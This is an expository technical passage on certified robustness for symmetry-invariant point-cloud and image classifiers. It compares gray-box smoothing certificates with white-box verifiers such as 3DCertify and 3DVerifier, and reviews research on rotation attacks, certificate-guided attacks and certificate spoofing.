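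Part of this situation occurs in real data. Schuchardt and Günnemann's handwritten-digit clouds have 1,024 points, but the original images have 784 pixels, so at least 240 points in every cloud are repeats. A certifier could use this without computing a full permanent. A classifier invariant under all permutations is also invariant under any smaller group of them, such as those that reorder points only within small clusters. The average over these within-cluster permutations is a product of small permanents, which a computer can evaluate exactly. The resulting certificate is valid, though it may be weaker than the tight one for all permutations.

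## Measured gains on point clouds

In theory, the tight certificate for rotation is always stronger than the orbit-based one. Schuchardt and Günnemann first compared the formulas over a range of artificial values, with no data or trained network, and found that the tight certificate was often much stronger. When they then certified classifiers of handwritten digits and three-dimensional objects, it brought no noticeable gain.

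### The formulas without data

One way to compare certificates is to fix a perturbation and find the smallest clean prediction probability $p$ at which each certificate covers it. A lower minimum is better because the certificate then also covers classifiers whose predictions are less consistent under noise. The black-box certificate requires $p > \Phi(\|\Delta\|_2/\sigma)$.

The first test was pure scaling, in which an attacker enlarges a two-dimensional cloud about the origin. No rotation brings the enlarged cloud closer to the original, so the orbit-based certificate is no better than the black-box one. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a cloud of norm 0.01 and $p = 0.8$, these two certificates cover perturbations up to about 0.4, while the tight certificate covers those up to 0.73. A single point at the origin gave the same distances, because the formula does not depend on the number of points and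 a norm of 0.01 is negligible compared with noise of 0.5.

For a cloud of negligible norm, the required probabilities work out as follows:

| Size of the perturbation | Required $p$, black-box and orbit-based | Required $p$, tight |
|---|---|---|
| $0.25\sigma$ | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| $0.5\sigma$ | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| $\sigma$ | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| $2\sigma$ | 0.977 | 0.920 |
| $3\sigma$ | 0.9987 | 0.993 |

Certificates of this kind require $p$ to be at least one half, so there is little room for improvement at small perturbations. At very large perturbations, both requirements are close to 1.

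The gain over the orbit-based certificate shrinks as the norm of the cloud grows relative to $\sigma$. This is because the noisy copies then stay near an almost straight piece of the orbit, and the orbit-based certificate already accounts for movement along it.

Schuchardt and Günnemann then varied the direction of the perturbation over a 100 × 100 grid, for norms from $0.01\sigma$ to $10\sigma$. With the smallest clouds and perturbations no larger than $\sigma$, the tight certificate beat the black-box one in every direction. With larger clouds, it did better only for perturbations close to pure rotations. The orbit-based certificate also handles these perturbations, so the researchers expected it to approximate the tight certificate well in practice.

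The most favourable cases may also never be useful. Two clouds of norm 0.01 are at most 0.02 apart, and noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ hides this difference almost completely. If a smoothed classifier assigns one of them a class with probability 0.8, the Gaussian bound implies that every other cloud of that norm gets the same class with probability at least 0.78. For two clouds to get different classes with probability 0.8 each, they must be at least $1.7\sigma$ apart, so at least one must have a norm of $0.84\sigma$ or more. But as the norm approaches $\sigma$, the two certificates become about equally strong against scaling.

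### Digits and objects as point clouds

For the second stage, Schuchardt and Günnemann turned the MNIST digits into two-dimensional point clouds. They merged the classes 6 and 9 because a rotation-invariant classifier cannot tell a 6 from an upside-down 9. Their three-dimensional data came from ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects in 40 categories. Every cloud in both datasets had 1,024 points.

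The experiments used three classifiers that are invariant under rotation and translation, all based on canonical poses. EnsPointNet averages a PointNet's class scores over the poses, while AttnPointNet weights the poses by self-attention. EnsDGCNN averages the scores of DGCNN, a network that links each point to its nearest neighbours and computes features from these links. The MNIST experiments used EnsPointNet, and the ModelNet40 experiments used all three. Each confidence bound came from 10,000 samples, with a stated confidence of 99.9%.

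The smoothed models were at least 50% accurate for $\sigma$ up to 0.25, and Schuchardt and Günnemann considered less accurate models to be of no practical use. The average norm of the point clouds was 10.67 for MNIST and 19.17 for ModelNet40. Even at the largest useful noise level, these averages were 43 and 77 times $\sigma$, far outside the range where the tight certificate has a clear advantage.

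The ratio is so high partly because the norm adds up over all the points. With 1,024 points, the norm is 32 times the typical distance of a point from the origin, so that distance is only about 0.33 for MNIST. Noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ moves each point by about 0.35, which scrambles individual points even though $\sigma$ is small relative to the norm of the whole cloud. Clouds with few points would have a much lower ratio, and the tight certificate might help more there. But a classifier with fewer points would probably also tolerate less noise, and the experiments did not vary the number of points.

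### Certified accuracy under rotation

To test rotation on MNIST, Schuchardt and Günnemann drew a random perturbation of fixed norm, added it to a test cloud and rotated the result by an angle between 0° and 90°. They did this ten times for each of the 10,000 test clouds, which gave 100,000 perturbed inputs per angle. They counted the perturbed inputs for which the original prediction was correct and the certificate guaranteed it would not change. This measure averages over random perturbations, whereas ordinary certified accuracy requires a guarantee for every perturbation of a given size.

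With $\sigma = 0.1$, the black-box result fell almost to zero at a rotation of 2°. This rotation moves an MNIST cloud of average norm by about 0.37, more than the sampling cap of 0.32, so only clouds with a norm below about 9.2 can still receive a black-box certificate at 2°. On ModelNet40, where the norms are larger, a rotation of about 1.2° around a typical axis moves an average cloud by 0.32.

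Both gray-box results stayed nearly constant from 0° to 90°. The theory predicts this, because rotating an input does not change its aligned distance from the original. The gray-box advantage therefore depends on how much rotation the experimenters applied. At 0°, there is almost none. An MNIST cloud has 2,048 coordinates, and the best rotation and translation can cancel only about three dimensions of a small random perturbation, which shortens it by less than 0.1%. Accounting for these two symmetries therefore helps a great deal if the scanner may be tilted, but hardly at all if an attacker moves points independently.

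On MNIST, the lower estimate of the tight certificate never gave a higher certified accuracy than the orbit-based certificate. The exact tight bound is at least as strong as the orbit-based one, but the safety margins in its extra sampling steps lower the estimate. Schuchardt and Günnemann also plotted an upper estimate, which is not a valid certificate, to show how much the sampling might be lowering the result. On ModelNet40, the tight certificate gave no noticeable improvement for any of the three classifiers.

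The tight certificate also takes longer to compute than the orbit-based one. In two dimensions it takes 0.05 seconds per perturbed input, so checking 100,000 perturbed MNIST clouds for one angle takes about 83 minutes on one processor. In three dimensions it takes 6.3 seconds per input, so checking ten perturbed copies of each of the 2,468 test objects in ModelNet40 would take about 43 hours.

### Scaling and the gain from translation invariance

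Schuchardt and Günnemann also tested pure scaling on MNIST. The two kinds of gray-box certificate gave similar certified accuracies, although the synthetic study of scaling had shown a clear advantage on tiny clouds. The tight certificate fell furthest behind at $\sigma = 0.1$, the smallest noise level in this test.

Adding translation invariance made a larger difference. At $\sigma = 0.2$, the certificates for rotation alone covered perturbations of at most about 0.62, close to the sampling cap of 0.64. The certificates for rotation and translation together still covered some predictions at 0.8. Perturbations of these two sizes correspond to enlarging a cloud of average norm by about 6% and 7.5%.

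This gain arises because the clouds are not centred on the origin. Enlarging such a cloud about the origin also shifts its mean, and a translation-invariant classifier is unaffected by that shift. Translation invariance would have added nothing in this test if the clouds had been centred beforehand.

### Limits of the evidence

The 2022 paper mentions molecules, medical images and LiDAR scans as motivation, but its experiments cover only MNIST and ModelNet40, which consist of clean, isolated shapes. Real scans have background clutter and missing surfaces, which could lower $p$ and therefore every certified radius. The orbit-based certificate was also shown to be a good approximation only for rotation, with or without translation. No tight certificate for permutations existed for comparison, and the repeated points in the MNIST clouds suggest that the approximation could be worse for permutations.

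Schuchardt and Günnemann report no error bars over repeated training runs. The 99.9% confidence level covers the random noise used to compute each certificate, but doesn't account for how much retraining the network would change certified accuracy. This makes the absolute accuracies less certain, but matters little for comparing the certificates, since they use the same trained model.

PointNet and DGCNN are small by current standards, and some newer models have no built-in symmetry. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) notes that a network trained on rotated copies of its data can learn approximate equivariance. The orbit-based theorem covers such a network only if the certifier can bound the remaining error. Built-in symmetry can also be slightly inexact in practice. *Equivariant Evidential Deep Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) tested networks that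 model the forces between atoms and found that random rotations slightly worsened the match between predicted uncertainty and actual error for every network, including the equivariant one. The paper lists finite numerical precision and the selection of neighbouring points, which DGCNN also does, among the likely causes. Larger models would also need more computation, since each certificate requires thousands of runs.

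### Replications and later uses

Schuchardt and Günnemann published their code, so other researchers can repeat the experiments, but no one appears to have done so independently. One of the paper's appendices gives $\alpha$ as 0.01, apparently a misprint, since the stated 99.9% confidence requires 0.001.

The closest later experiment is in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025), which also used ModelNet40 clouds of 1,024 points, with DGCNN as the main network. Its method, FreqCert, splits a cloud into 32 overlapping subsets according to the frequencies of a graph that links neighbouring points, classifies each subset and takes a majority vote. FreqCert certified some clouds at perturbations up to 0.12, while ordinary randomized smoothing certified none beyond 0.02. Zhou, Wang and Chen say that, to their knowledge, FreqCert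 is the first certification framework for point clouds under this kind of perturbation. They do not compare it with the 2022 certificates.

The smoothing baseline used $\sigma = 0.5$, twice the largest noise level that Schuchardt and Günnemann considered useful. A radius of 0.02 at that level requires a $p$ of only 0.52, so the network had almost certainly stopped recognising the noisy clouds. At $\sigma = 0.1$, a cloud with $p = 0.89$ would have a radius of 0.12. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well smoothing works on point clouds.

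The certified radius in Zhou and colleagues' theorem for FreqCert depends on the graph and on how the method forms the subsets, but not on any property of the classifier. Small movements of the points can leave every subset with the same members and still change the coordinates that the classifier receives. A classifier whose decision boundary lies very close to those coordinates could then change its answer within the certified radius. The theorem would need an additional assumption about the classifier to rule this out.

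Later work has made more use of the theory than of the experiments. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes a smoothing method that adds a dimension to the data, which the original classifier ignores. The paper cites the 2022 result to explain that its certificates are not tight because they leave this invariance out of the Neyman–Pearson step. It leaves certificates that are both tight and efficient to compute for future work. Schuchardt and colleagues extended the study of symmetry and robustness to graphs and molecules in 2023, and Schuchardt completed a dissertation on gray-box certificates for graph neural networks in 2026.

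## What an attacker can learn from the clean prediction probability

An attacker who knows only the clean input $X$, its clean prediction probability $p$, the noise level $\sigma$ and the classifier's symmetry group can compute the certified region, because the certifier uses exactly the same information. No attack within this region changes the smoothed classifier's answer, even if the attacker also has the model's weights. The attacker cannot tell from this information whether any attack outside the region works.

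### Limits in both directions

Let $X'$ be a perturbed input at an aligned distance $d$ from $X$, and let $P(X')$ be the probability that the base classifier returns $y^*$ on noisy copies of it. The Gaussian bound gives the lowest value $P(X')$ can have. Applying the same bound to all the other classes together, which start with a probability of $1 - p$, gives the highest:

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right) \le P(X') \le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

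For $p = 0.8$, the limits are:

| Aligned distance | Lowest possible $P(X')$ | Highest possible $P(X')$ |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5\sigma$ | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| $0.84\sigma$ (edge of the region) | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| $\sigma$ | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| $2\sigma$ | 0.12 | 0.998 |

An attack can succeed only where $P(X')$ is at most one half. The upper limit on $P(X')$ starts at $p$ and rises with distance, so it always stays above one half. The attacker can therefore use $p$ to rule out places to search, but not to guarantee that an attack will succeed.

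For any input outside the tight region, some invariant classifier with the same $p$ fails there, but no attack can fool certain other invariant classifiers with the same $p$. For example, let $g$ divide the norm of the centred cloud by 0.001 and return $y^*$ whenever the fractional part of the result is below 0.8. Rotating, shifting or reordering the cloud doesn't change this norm, so $g$ is invariant. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the noise spreads the norm over hundreds of intervals of length 0.001, so about 80% of noisy copies get the label $y^*$ whatever the input is. The smoothed classifier then returns $y^*$ everywhere. It would be useless in practice, but an attacker who knows only $p$ and the group cannot rule it out.

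Even if the model is as fragile as $p$ allows, the attacker doesn't know in which direction. The worst-case half-space for a translation-invariant classifier can face any direction that does not shift the whole cloud. For a cloud of 1,024 points in space, a random perturbation typically has only about 1/55 of its length perpendicular to the half-space's boundary, and half of all random perturbations point away from the boundary. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.8$, the certified radius is 0.21, but a random perturbation towards the boundary would typically need a norm of about 12 to change the prediction, which is more than half the norm of an average ModelNet40 cloud.

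The attacker can still use $p$ to choose targets. At this noise level, an attacker who can change an input by at most 0.2 can skip every input with $p$ above 0.79. For the other inputs, a low $p$ only suggests that an attack might work.

### How symmetry narrows the search

Schuchardt and colleagues define the perturbed inputs in a symmetric task as those an attacker can reach by making a small perturbation and then applying a transformation from the group. If the classifier is invariant, the transformation does not help the attacker. When a deformed and rotated point cloud fools the classifier, the copy rotated to align best with the original also fools it and is at least as close to the original. An attacker who wants the smallest successful perturbation therefore needs to search only among aligned inputs.

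For a centred cloud in the plane and a classifier invariant under translation and rotation, this means ignoring three directions. Two shift all the points together, and the third is $X^{\perp}$, the direction in which the cloud starts to move when it turns. A rotation follows a curve, so a straight step along $X^{\perp}$ also enlarges the cloud a little. For the four-corner rectangle, the perturbation $0.1X^{\perp}$ has a raw size of 0.32. It turns the rectangle about the origin by 5.7° and enlarges it by 0.5%, which leaves an aligned distance of 0.016.

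An attacker who ignores three directions has five of the rectangle's eight dimensions left to search. For 1,024 points in three-dimensional space, translation and rotation remove only 6 of 3,072 directions, so the search hardly shrinks. Permutation invariance makes about $10^{2640}$ orderings of the cloud equivalent but removes no directions, and most of those orderings are too far from $X$ for an attacker who makes small changes to reach.

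Symmetry also helps the attacker, because a point cloud that fools an invariant classifier fools it at every position and angle, and in every order of its points. With an ordinary network, rotating the cloud might make the attack fail.

### Rotation attacks on models without the symmetry

If a model is not invariant, moving an input along its orbit can fool it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks*, tested four networks, including PointNet and DGCNN. The training data included random rotations about the vertical axis, but the attack could rotate objects about all three axes. It used only the models' outputs and learned which ranges of angles tended to work. A single rotation fooled the networks on 80% to 93% of the ModelNet40 objects they had classified correctly, and allowing up to ten attempts raised this to 96%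 to 98%. Each rotated object has an aligned distance of zero from the original, so the attack would never succeed against an exactly rotation-invariant classifier. Schuchardt and Günnemann cite the success of such attacks as a reason to build invariant models.

The attack succeeded much less often with small rotations. With up to 100 attempts on PointNet, it succeeded on 70% of objects when each angle was at most 11.25°, and on 5% when the limit was 2.8°. A second attack, which had access to the network's gradients, still succeeded on over 95% of objects at the smaller limit. But it also deformed the objects, on average enough to stretch one by about 13% or squeeze it by about 16% in some direction, so rotation invariance alone would not prevent this attack.

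Zhao and colleagues also trained PointNet on randomly rotated objects. When they rotated every training object, average accuracy fell to 69%. When they rotated only 10% to 30% of them, accuracy stayed around 90%, but the rotation attack still succeeded about 80% of the time.

An architecture designed for rotations does not always prevent these attacks either. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested three kinds of image network with rotations of up to 10° and shifts of up to 3 pixels. On CIFAR-10, a network equivariant to quarter-turns and reflections reduced the success rate of rotation attacks from 78% to 52%. On MNIST, rotation attacks succeeded more often against a network designed for arbitrary angles (4.8%) than against an ordinary one (1.2%).

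Symmetry under quarter-turns does not guarantee invariance to a 10° turn, which also requires interpolating between pixels. So these networks were not exactly invariant under the attacks used against them. Dumont and colleagues found no significant added robustness against standard attacks that change individual pixels. This fits the theory, because such attacks mostly move the input off its orbit, where symmetry alone gives no guarantee.

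### What happens when certificates are disclosed

The attackers in these early experiments had no certificates. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, designed an attack that uses them. If the model still classifies an input correctly, the certificate there shows how far the search must move before it can find an error. Once the search has found a misclassified input, the certificate there shows how far that input can be moved back towards the original while remaining misclassified.

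The paper reports that this attack found the smallest perturbation 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10%. In individual experiments on smoothed classifiers, it found the smallest perturbation for 63% to 97% of images. The gain was largest on ImageNet, but the comparison there is less reliable. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the new attack succeeded on 63% of images and its main competitor on 82%, so the medians come from different sets of images. The researchers also tuned the competing attacks on only 50 ImageNet images to limit the computation required.

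The attackers in this study had access to much more than $p$. They knew $\sigma$ and could compute gradients through the smoothed classifier, whose final step the researchers had replaced with a differentiable approximation. They could also obtain class probabilities at every point the search visited, not just at the clean input. An appendix describes this as white-box access to the full model and its parameters. According to the same appendix, a rough estimate of $\sigma$ can be enough, since overestimating it by 50% still led to smaller perturbations in some conditions.

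Anyone with this much access can draw the noisy copies and compute the certificates themselves. The experiments therefore show that certificates help a strong attacker, but not how much publishing them would help a weak one. Cullen and colleagues recommend releasing only the predicted label, because anyone with the class probabilities and $\sigma$ can reconstruct the certificate. They did not test how well withholding the probabilities protects a model, and they note that an attacker could still train a substitute model. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for general-purpose AI, lists the exploitation of certificates as a source of risk.

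An earlier experiment suggests that attackers who see only labels find it much harder to get close to the certified region. In *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) ran three label-only attacks on smoothed ImageNet classifiers, with up to 2,000 queries per image. The perturbations they found were at least 30 times larger than the certified radius. In the 2024 study, the median successful perturbation on ImageNet was about 2.3 times the certified radius at $\sigma = 0.5$. The two studies used different networks and noise levels, so the difference only roughly indicates how much the extra access helps.

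Maho and colleagues also found that the attacks did worse when the classifier used fewer noisy copies per vote. Near the decision boundary, the classifier's answer then varied from one query to the next, which disrupted the search. An attacker might overcome this variation by repeating each query, so it doesn't guarantee robustness.

### Large certificates for wrong answers

Attackers can also try to obtain a certificate for a wrong answer. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, called this spoofing. Their attack makes smooth changes to an image that have a large norm but are hard to notice. The changes move the image deep into the region of a wrong class, where nearly all noisy copies get the same wrong label. The average certified radii were:

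| Dataset | $\sigma$ | Unmodified images | Spoofed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong answers received larger certificates than the right ones at every noise level. On ImageNet, they were only slightly larger at the lowest noise level and not larger at the other two, although the researchers tried only ten of the possible wrong classes there. Ghiasi and colleagues also spoofed certificates that come from bounding the output of each network layer rather than from smoothing. When the certificates covered changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, about 33% of attacked images were misclassified and certified, while about 28% of unmodified images were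 correctly classified and certified.

Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, achieved this with smaller perturbations by changing only the parts of a photograph that matter most to the classifier. Their attackers had the full model and knew $\sigma$. In one example, a perturbation of norm 4 changed a photograph's certified radius from 0.40 to 1.23 for a wrong class. The 2020 attack needed a perturbation of norm 13.28 to reach 1.14 on the same photograph. Against an ensemble of three networks at $\sigma = 0.25$, the new attack succeeded almost every time and the older one about 40% of the time.

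Vo and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, but in their user study they asked participants only which of two attacked images looked more natural. Participants chose the new attack's images in 58% to 74% of cases. Some attacks that failed to obtain a certificate for a chosen wrong class made the classifier abstain instead. With a norm of 2 and $\sigma = 0.5$, this happened on 84% of images.

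Both papers acknowledge that the spoofed certificates are true. A certificate issued for $X'$ guarantees only that $f$ gives the same answer everywhere within some radius $r'$ of $X'$, not that the answer is correct. The original input $X$ has a different prediction, with its own certified radius $r$, so the two certified balls cannot overlap. This gives a lower limit on the perturbation that a spoofed certificate requires:

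$$\|X' - X\|_2 \ge r + r'.$$

In the example from Vo and colleagues, the limit is $0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63$, well below the actual perturbation of 4.

A certificate can also be false, but only if the proof or software has an error or, for a probabilistic certificate, the noise draw is unlucky. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes two bugs and a rounding problem in an existing certifier. One bug let someone who chose a model's initial weights make the software certify inputs that were not robust. The paper's remedy is a certifier whose code has been proved correct. That would not prevent spoofing, because a spoofed certificate contains no error.

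*MRCert* (2026) addresses spoofing for a narrower kind of attack, in which someone covers part of an image with a patch. The method is meant to certify images that already contain the patch. On ImageNet, its guaranteed performance on this task exceeded an earlier method's by 8.2% and 3.5% for the two patch sizes tested.

### No attacks on invariance-aware certificates yet

No one appears to have tested any of these attacks on an invariance-aware certificate. The studies of disclosure and spoofing tested attacks on image classifiers whose certificates ignore symmetry, and the studies of rotation tested attacks on networks without certificates. Schuchardt and Günnemann did not search for adversarial examples in their experiments.

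For a spoofed certificate, the aligned distance between $X$ and $X'$ must also be at least $r + r'$. This is because any transformed copy of $X'$ has the same prediction and certified radius as $X'$, so its certified ball cannot overlap the one around $X$ either. Shifting or turning the cloud does not change the aligned distance, so the attacker has to reshape it. This makes spoofing no harder for an attacker who already planned to move points independently.

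For the same reason, an attack guided by disclosed certificates would probably work about as well on a large invariant point-cloud classifier as on an ordinary smoothed one. An experiment would still be useful for finding the smallest successful perturbation, measured by aligned distance. No certificate could extend past that distance, so comparing it with the certified radius would show how much room there is for a stronger guarantee.

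### Is a certified model secure?

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certification does not yet make a model secure. Attacked inputs can be certified too, so users cannot use a certificate to tell them from clean ones. They worry that people who read "certified" as "safe" will neglect other protections, and they call this result "security theater".

They also point out that attackers need not keep their changes small by the measure the certifier chose. If an attacker changes all 3,072 coordinates of a point cloud equally, a Frobenius radius of 0.21 covers changes of only about 0.004 to each. Ordinary certificates are also unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. For classifiers with exactly the right symmetry, invariance-aware certificates remove this last weakness but not the others.

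The position paper accepts in principle the objection that a partial guarantee is still an improvement, but it expects misunderstandings to cancel out the benefit. It gives no measurements of how users interpret certificates and calls for research on the question.

The best reply is in an earlier paper, *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, where Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend certificates for perturbations of limited norm (ℓp is a family of norms that includes the Frobenius norm). They regard robustness to such perturbations as a minimum requirement for using a model where security matters. Certificates also end the contest between new attacks and new defences for attacks within the limit.

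They also describe a way to use certificates after deployment. The system computes a certificate for each input it receives and declines to answer if the radius is too small. Suppose the radius is 0.5 and an attacker has changed the input by 0.3. The original then lies inside the certified ball, so the system gives the same answer as it would have without the attack. It doesn't need to detect the tampering or have access to the original input. With an invariance-aware certificate, this holds even if the attacker also rotated or shifted the input by any amount.

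Mangal and colleagues concede that few practitioners use certified defences and that real attackers may not keep to a norm limit. The two papers agree about what a certificate proves and disagree mainly about how much that is worth in practice. The reply is convincing where something other than the model limits the attacker, for example if a person can displace the points in a laser scan only slightly. It is much weaker where an attacker can submit any file. The attacker's wish to avoid notice is not a reliable limit either. Vo and colleagues spoofed certificates with changes that were several times larger than the certified radius but that they still considered imperceptible.

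## White-box certificates and certificates for ranges of transformations

A white-box certificate is produced by a verifier, software that uses the network's weights to bound each layer's outputs over a set of inputs and then checks whether the predicted class always scores highest. Because the verifier doesn't rely on random samples, its proof holds with certainty. The proof also applies to the original network instead of a smoothed one. But the bounds usually get looser from layer to layer, and max-pooling, the step that makes PointNet invariant to permutation, loosens them greatly.

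### Bounding a network layer by layer

Take a cloud of two points on a line, at $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 4$, and a classifier that returns "narrow" if the points are less than 10 apart. We can build this classifier in the same way as PointNet. A linear layer with the same weights for every point computes two features, $x_i$ and $-x_i$. Max-pooling then takes the largest value of each feature over the points:

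$$A = \max(x_1, x_2), \qquad B = \max(-x_1, -x_2).$$

The classifier returns "narrow" if the width of the cloud, $A + B$, is below 10. Suppose an attacker can add any perturbation of norm up to 3.5.

The simplest method tracks an interval for each number. Neither point can move by more than 3.5, so $x_1$ lies in $[-3.5, 3.5]$ and $x_2$ in $[0.5, 7.5]$. After the linear layer, the second feature lies in $[-3.5, 3.5]$ for the first point and $[-7.5, -0.5]$ for the second. A maximum can't exceed the largest upper bound on its inputs, so $A \le 7.5$ and $B \le 3.5$. These bounds allow a width of up to 11, so the verifier can't certify the prediction.

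The prediction is in fact safe, because no perturbation of this size can make the cloud wider than $4 + 3.5\sqrt{2}$, or about 8.95. The intervals don't account for both points sharing one budget. To reach $x_2 = 7.5$, the attacker must use the whole budget and leave $x_1$ where it is.

A better verifier bounds each quantity by a linear function of the input instead of a constant. Here, two valid bounds are

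$$A \le 3.5 + \tfrac{4}{7}(x_2 - 0.5), \qquad B \le -0.5 + \tfrac{4}{7}(3.5 - x_1).$$

Adding them gives $A + B \le 3 + \tfrac{4}{7}(x_2 - x_1 + 3)$. The attacker can raise $x_2 - x_1$ to at most 8.95, so the width is at most 9.83 and the prediction is certified. Repeating the calculation with different radii, usually by binary search, gives the largest radius that each method can certify:

| Method | Largest certified radius |
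|---|---|
| Intervals | 3.00 |
| Linear bounds | 3.59 |
| Exact answer | 4.24 |

### Why max-pooling is hard to bound

A lower bound on a maximum is easy to find, because the maximum is at least as large as any of its inputs, but an upper bound has to hold whichever input is largest. In the example, the intervals for $x_1$ and $x_2$ don't overlap for perturbations smaller than 2, so the verifier can replace $A$ with $x_2$. For larger perturbations the intervals overlap, and a verifier that uses only the intervals has to allow for either point supplying the maximum, even though $x_1$ can exceed $x_2$ only if the perturbation is larger than $4/\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83.

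A verifier could get an exact answer by treating every case separately, but PointNet has far too many cases. It pools hundreds of features over as many as 1,024 points, and each feature can have its maximum at a different point. Exact verification is NP-complete even for networks that use only linear layers and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) introduced 3DCertify, the first verifier for point-cloud networks. It builds on DeepPoly, an existing verifier that uses linear bounds but falls back on a constant upper bound at a max-pooling layer. 3DCertify instead computes the convex hull of all the cases and keeps one of its sloped faces as the upper bound. For the two-point cloud, this gives the linear bounds above. Finding the hull takes time exponential in the number of inputs,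 so 3DCertify pools the points in groups of at most ten and then pools the results.

The sloped bound helps, but certification still gets much harder as the number of points grows. Lorenz and colleagues tested rotations of up to 3° in either direction about the vertical axis on ModelNet40 objects. The table gives the share of correctly classified objects that each method certified:

| Points per cloud | DeepPoly's bound | 3DCertify's bound |
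|---|---|---|
| 64 | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| 256 | 51.1% | 66.7% |
| 1,024 | 28.1% | 37.1% |

In another test, an attacker could change every coordinate independently by up to 0.01, in point clouds scaled to fit a sphere of radius 1. For a network with ordinary training, 3DCertify certified none of the 64-point clouds. Training the network to keep its interval bounds small raised the certified share to 91.4%, but accuracy fell from 85.7% to 77.6%. So a white-box certificate may depend as much on training the network to be verifiable as on the verifier, just as smoothing depends on training with noise.

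Replacing the maximum with an average removes the problem at the pooling layer, because an average is linear, so the verifier can represent it exactly. But with the same interval training, the average-pooling network was less accurate (72.7%), and 3DCertify certified a smaller share of its correct predictions (85.3%).

*Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents a formula that gives a sloped bound directly from the two largest upper limits, without computing a hull. In tests on image networks, the method certified radii up to 40% larger than 3DCertify's and ran up to five times faster. It also applies to PointNet.

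### PointNet with its alignment network

3DCertify can't handle the T-Net, a small alignment network in the complete PointNet. The T-Net computes a matrix from the point cloud, and the model multiplies every point by this matrix to align the cloud. A perturbation changes both the points and the matrix, so the verifier has to bound a product of two uncertain numbers.

Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *3DVerifier*, solved this with a short inequality. If $x \ge l_x$ and $y \ge l_y$, then $(x - l_x)(y - l_y) \ge 0$, and multiplying out gives

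$$xy \ge l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y.$$

The right-hand side is linear in $x$ and $y$, so the verifier can carry it through the remaining layers. A similar inequality gives the upper bound. 3DVerifier also handles limits on the Frobenius norm, whereas 3DCertify limits the change to each coordinate.

PointNet is exactly permutation-invariant, but its alignment network doesn't make it exactly rotation-invariant. The network learns to align each input to a pose, but nothing guarantees that a chair and a rotated copy of it will end up in the same pose.

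### A graph network with two kinds of bound

Verifiers also exist for graph convolutional networks, which classify a node by combining its attributes with those of its neighbours. Schuchardt and colleagues tested two of these verifiers on Cora-ML, a graph of research papers linked by citations, against an attacker who flips binary node attributes.

The first layer is linear in the attributes, so if every flip counts equally toward the attacker's budget of $k$ flips, the worst case for a given feature is the $k$ flips that change it most. If there are also limits for individual nodes, or if insertions and deletions use up different amounts of the budget, finding the worst case becomes a small knapsack problem that can be solved efficiently.

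After that, the two verifiers use different bounds. With intervals, the largest number of flips certified for any node was 10. A convex relaxation, which encloses the possible outputs of each ReLU in a small convex region, certified some predictions against more than 50 flips. A small white-box certificate may therefore come from loose bounds rather than a fragile network. Renumbering the graph's nodes reorders this network's predictions in the same way, so both guarantees also hold for every renumbering.

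### White-box and gray-box guarantees compared

| | White-box | Gray-box, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Deterministic | Holds with a chosen probability, such as 99.9% |
| Model certified | The original network | The smoothed classifier |
| Architectures | Those whose every operation the verifier can bound | Any network with the required symmetry |
| Cost of a certificate | Grows with the network and the number of points | Thousands of ordinary runs of the network |
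| Main reason the region is too small | Loose bounds on the layers | The proof must hold for the worst-case classifier |

Deterministic guarantees also exist for other kinds of attack. For example, *PointCert* (2023) covers attackers who add, delete or modify a limited number of points, no matter how far they move them.

Schuchardt and colleagues compared their smoothing certificates with the published results for 3DVerifier. Both apply to permutation-invariant classifiers of ModelNet40 objects. 3DVerifier certified an average radius of 0.959 for a complete PointNet with 80% accuracy. Smoothing, with $\sigma$ between 0.05 and 0.25, certified perturbations of at most about 0.8, which is also the largest radius that 10,000 noisy copies can certify at $\sigma = 0.25$. The smoothed PointNet was 88% accurate at $\sigma = 0.05$ and 75.5% accurate at $\sigma = 0.25$.

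The white-box certificate is clearly stronger by these figures, since its average radius of 0.959 exceeds the largest radius from smoothing. But that average is weak evidence for white-box certificates in general, because it comes from 100 test clouds and one version of PointNet. For a shallower PointNet without the alignment network, also with 1,024 points, 3DVerifier's average radius was only 0.039.

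The result for the complete PointNet also has an unexplained inconsistency. The smallest certified radius among the test clouds is 0.006, but the smallest perturbation that fooled the network is reported as 0.00. If that figure is rounded, the attack used a perturbation below 0.005, which a correct certificate would have ruled out. The way Mu and colleagues rounded their results may be the cause.

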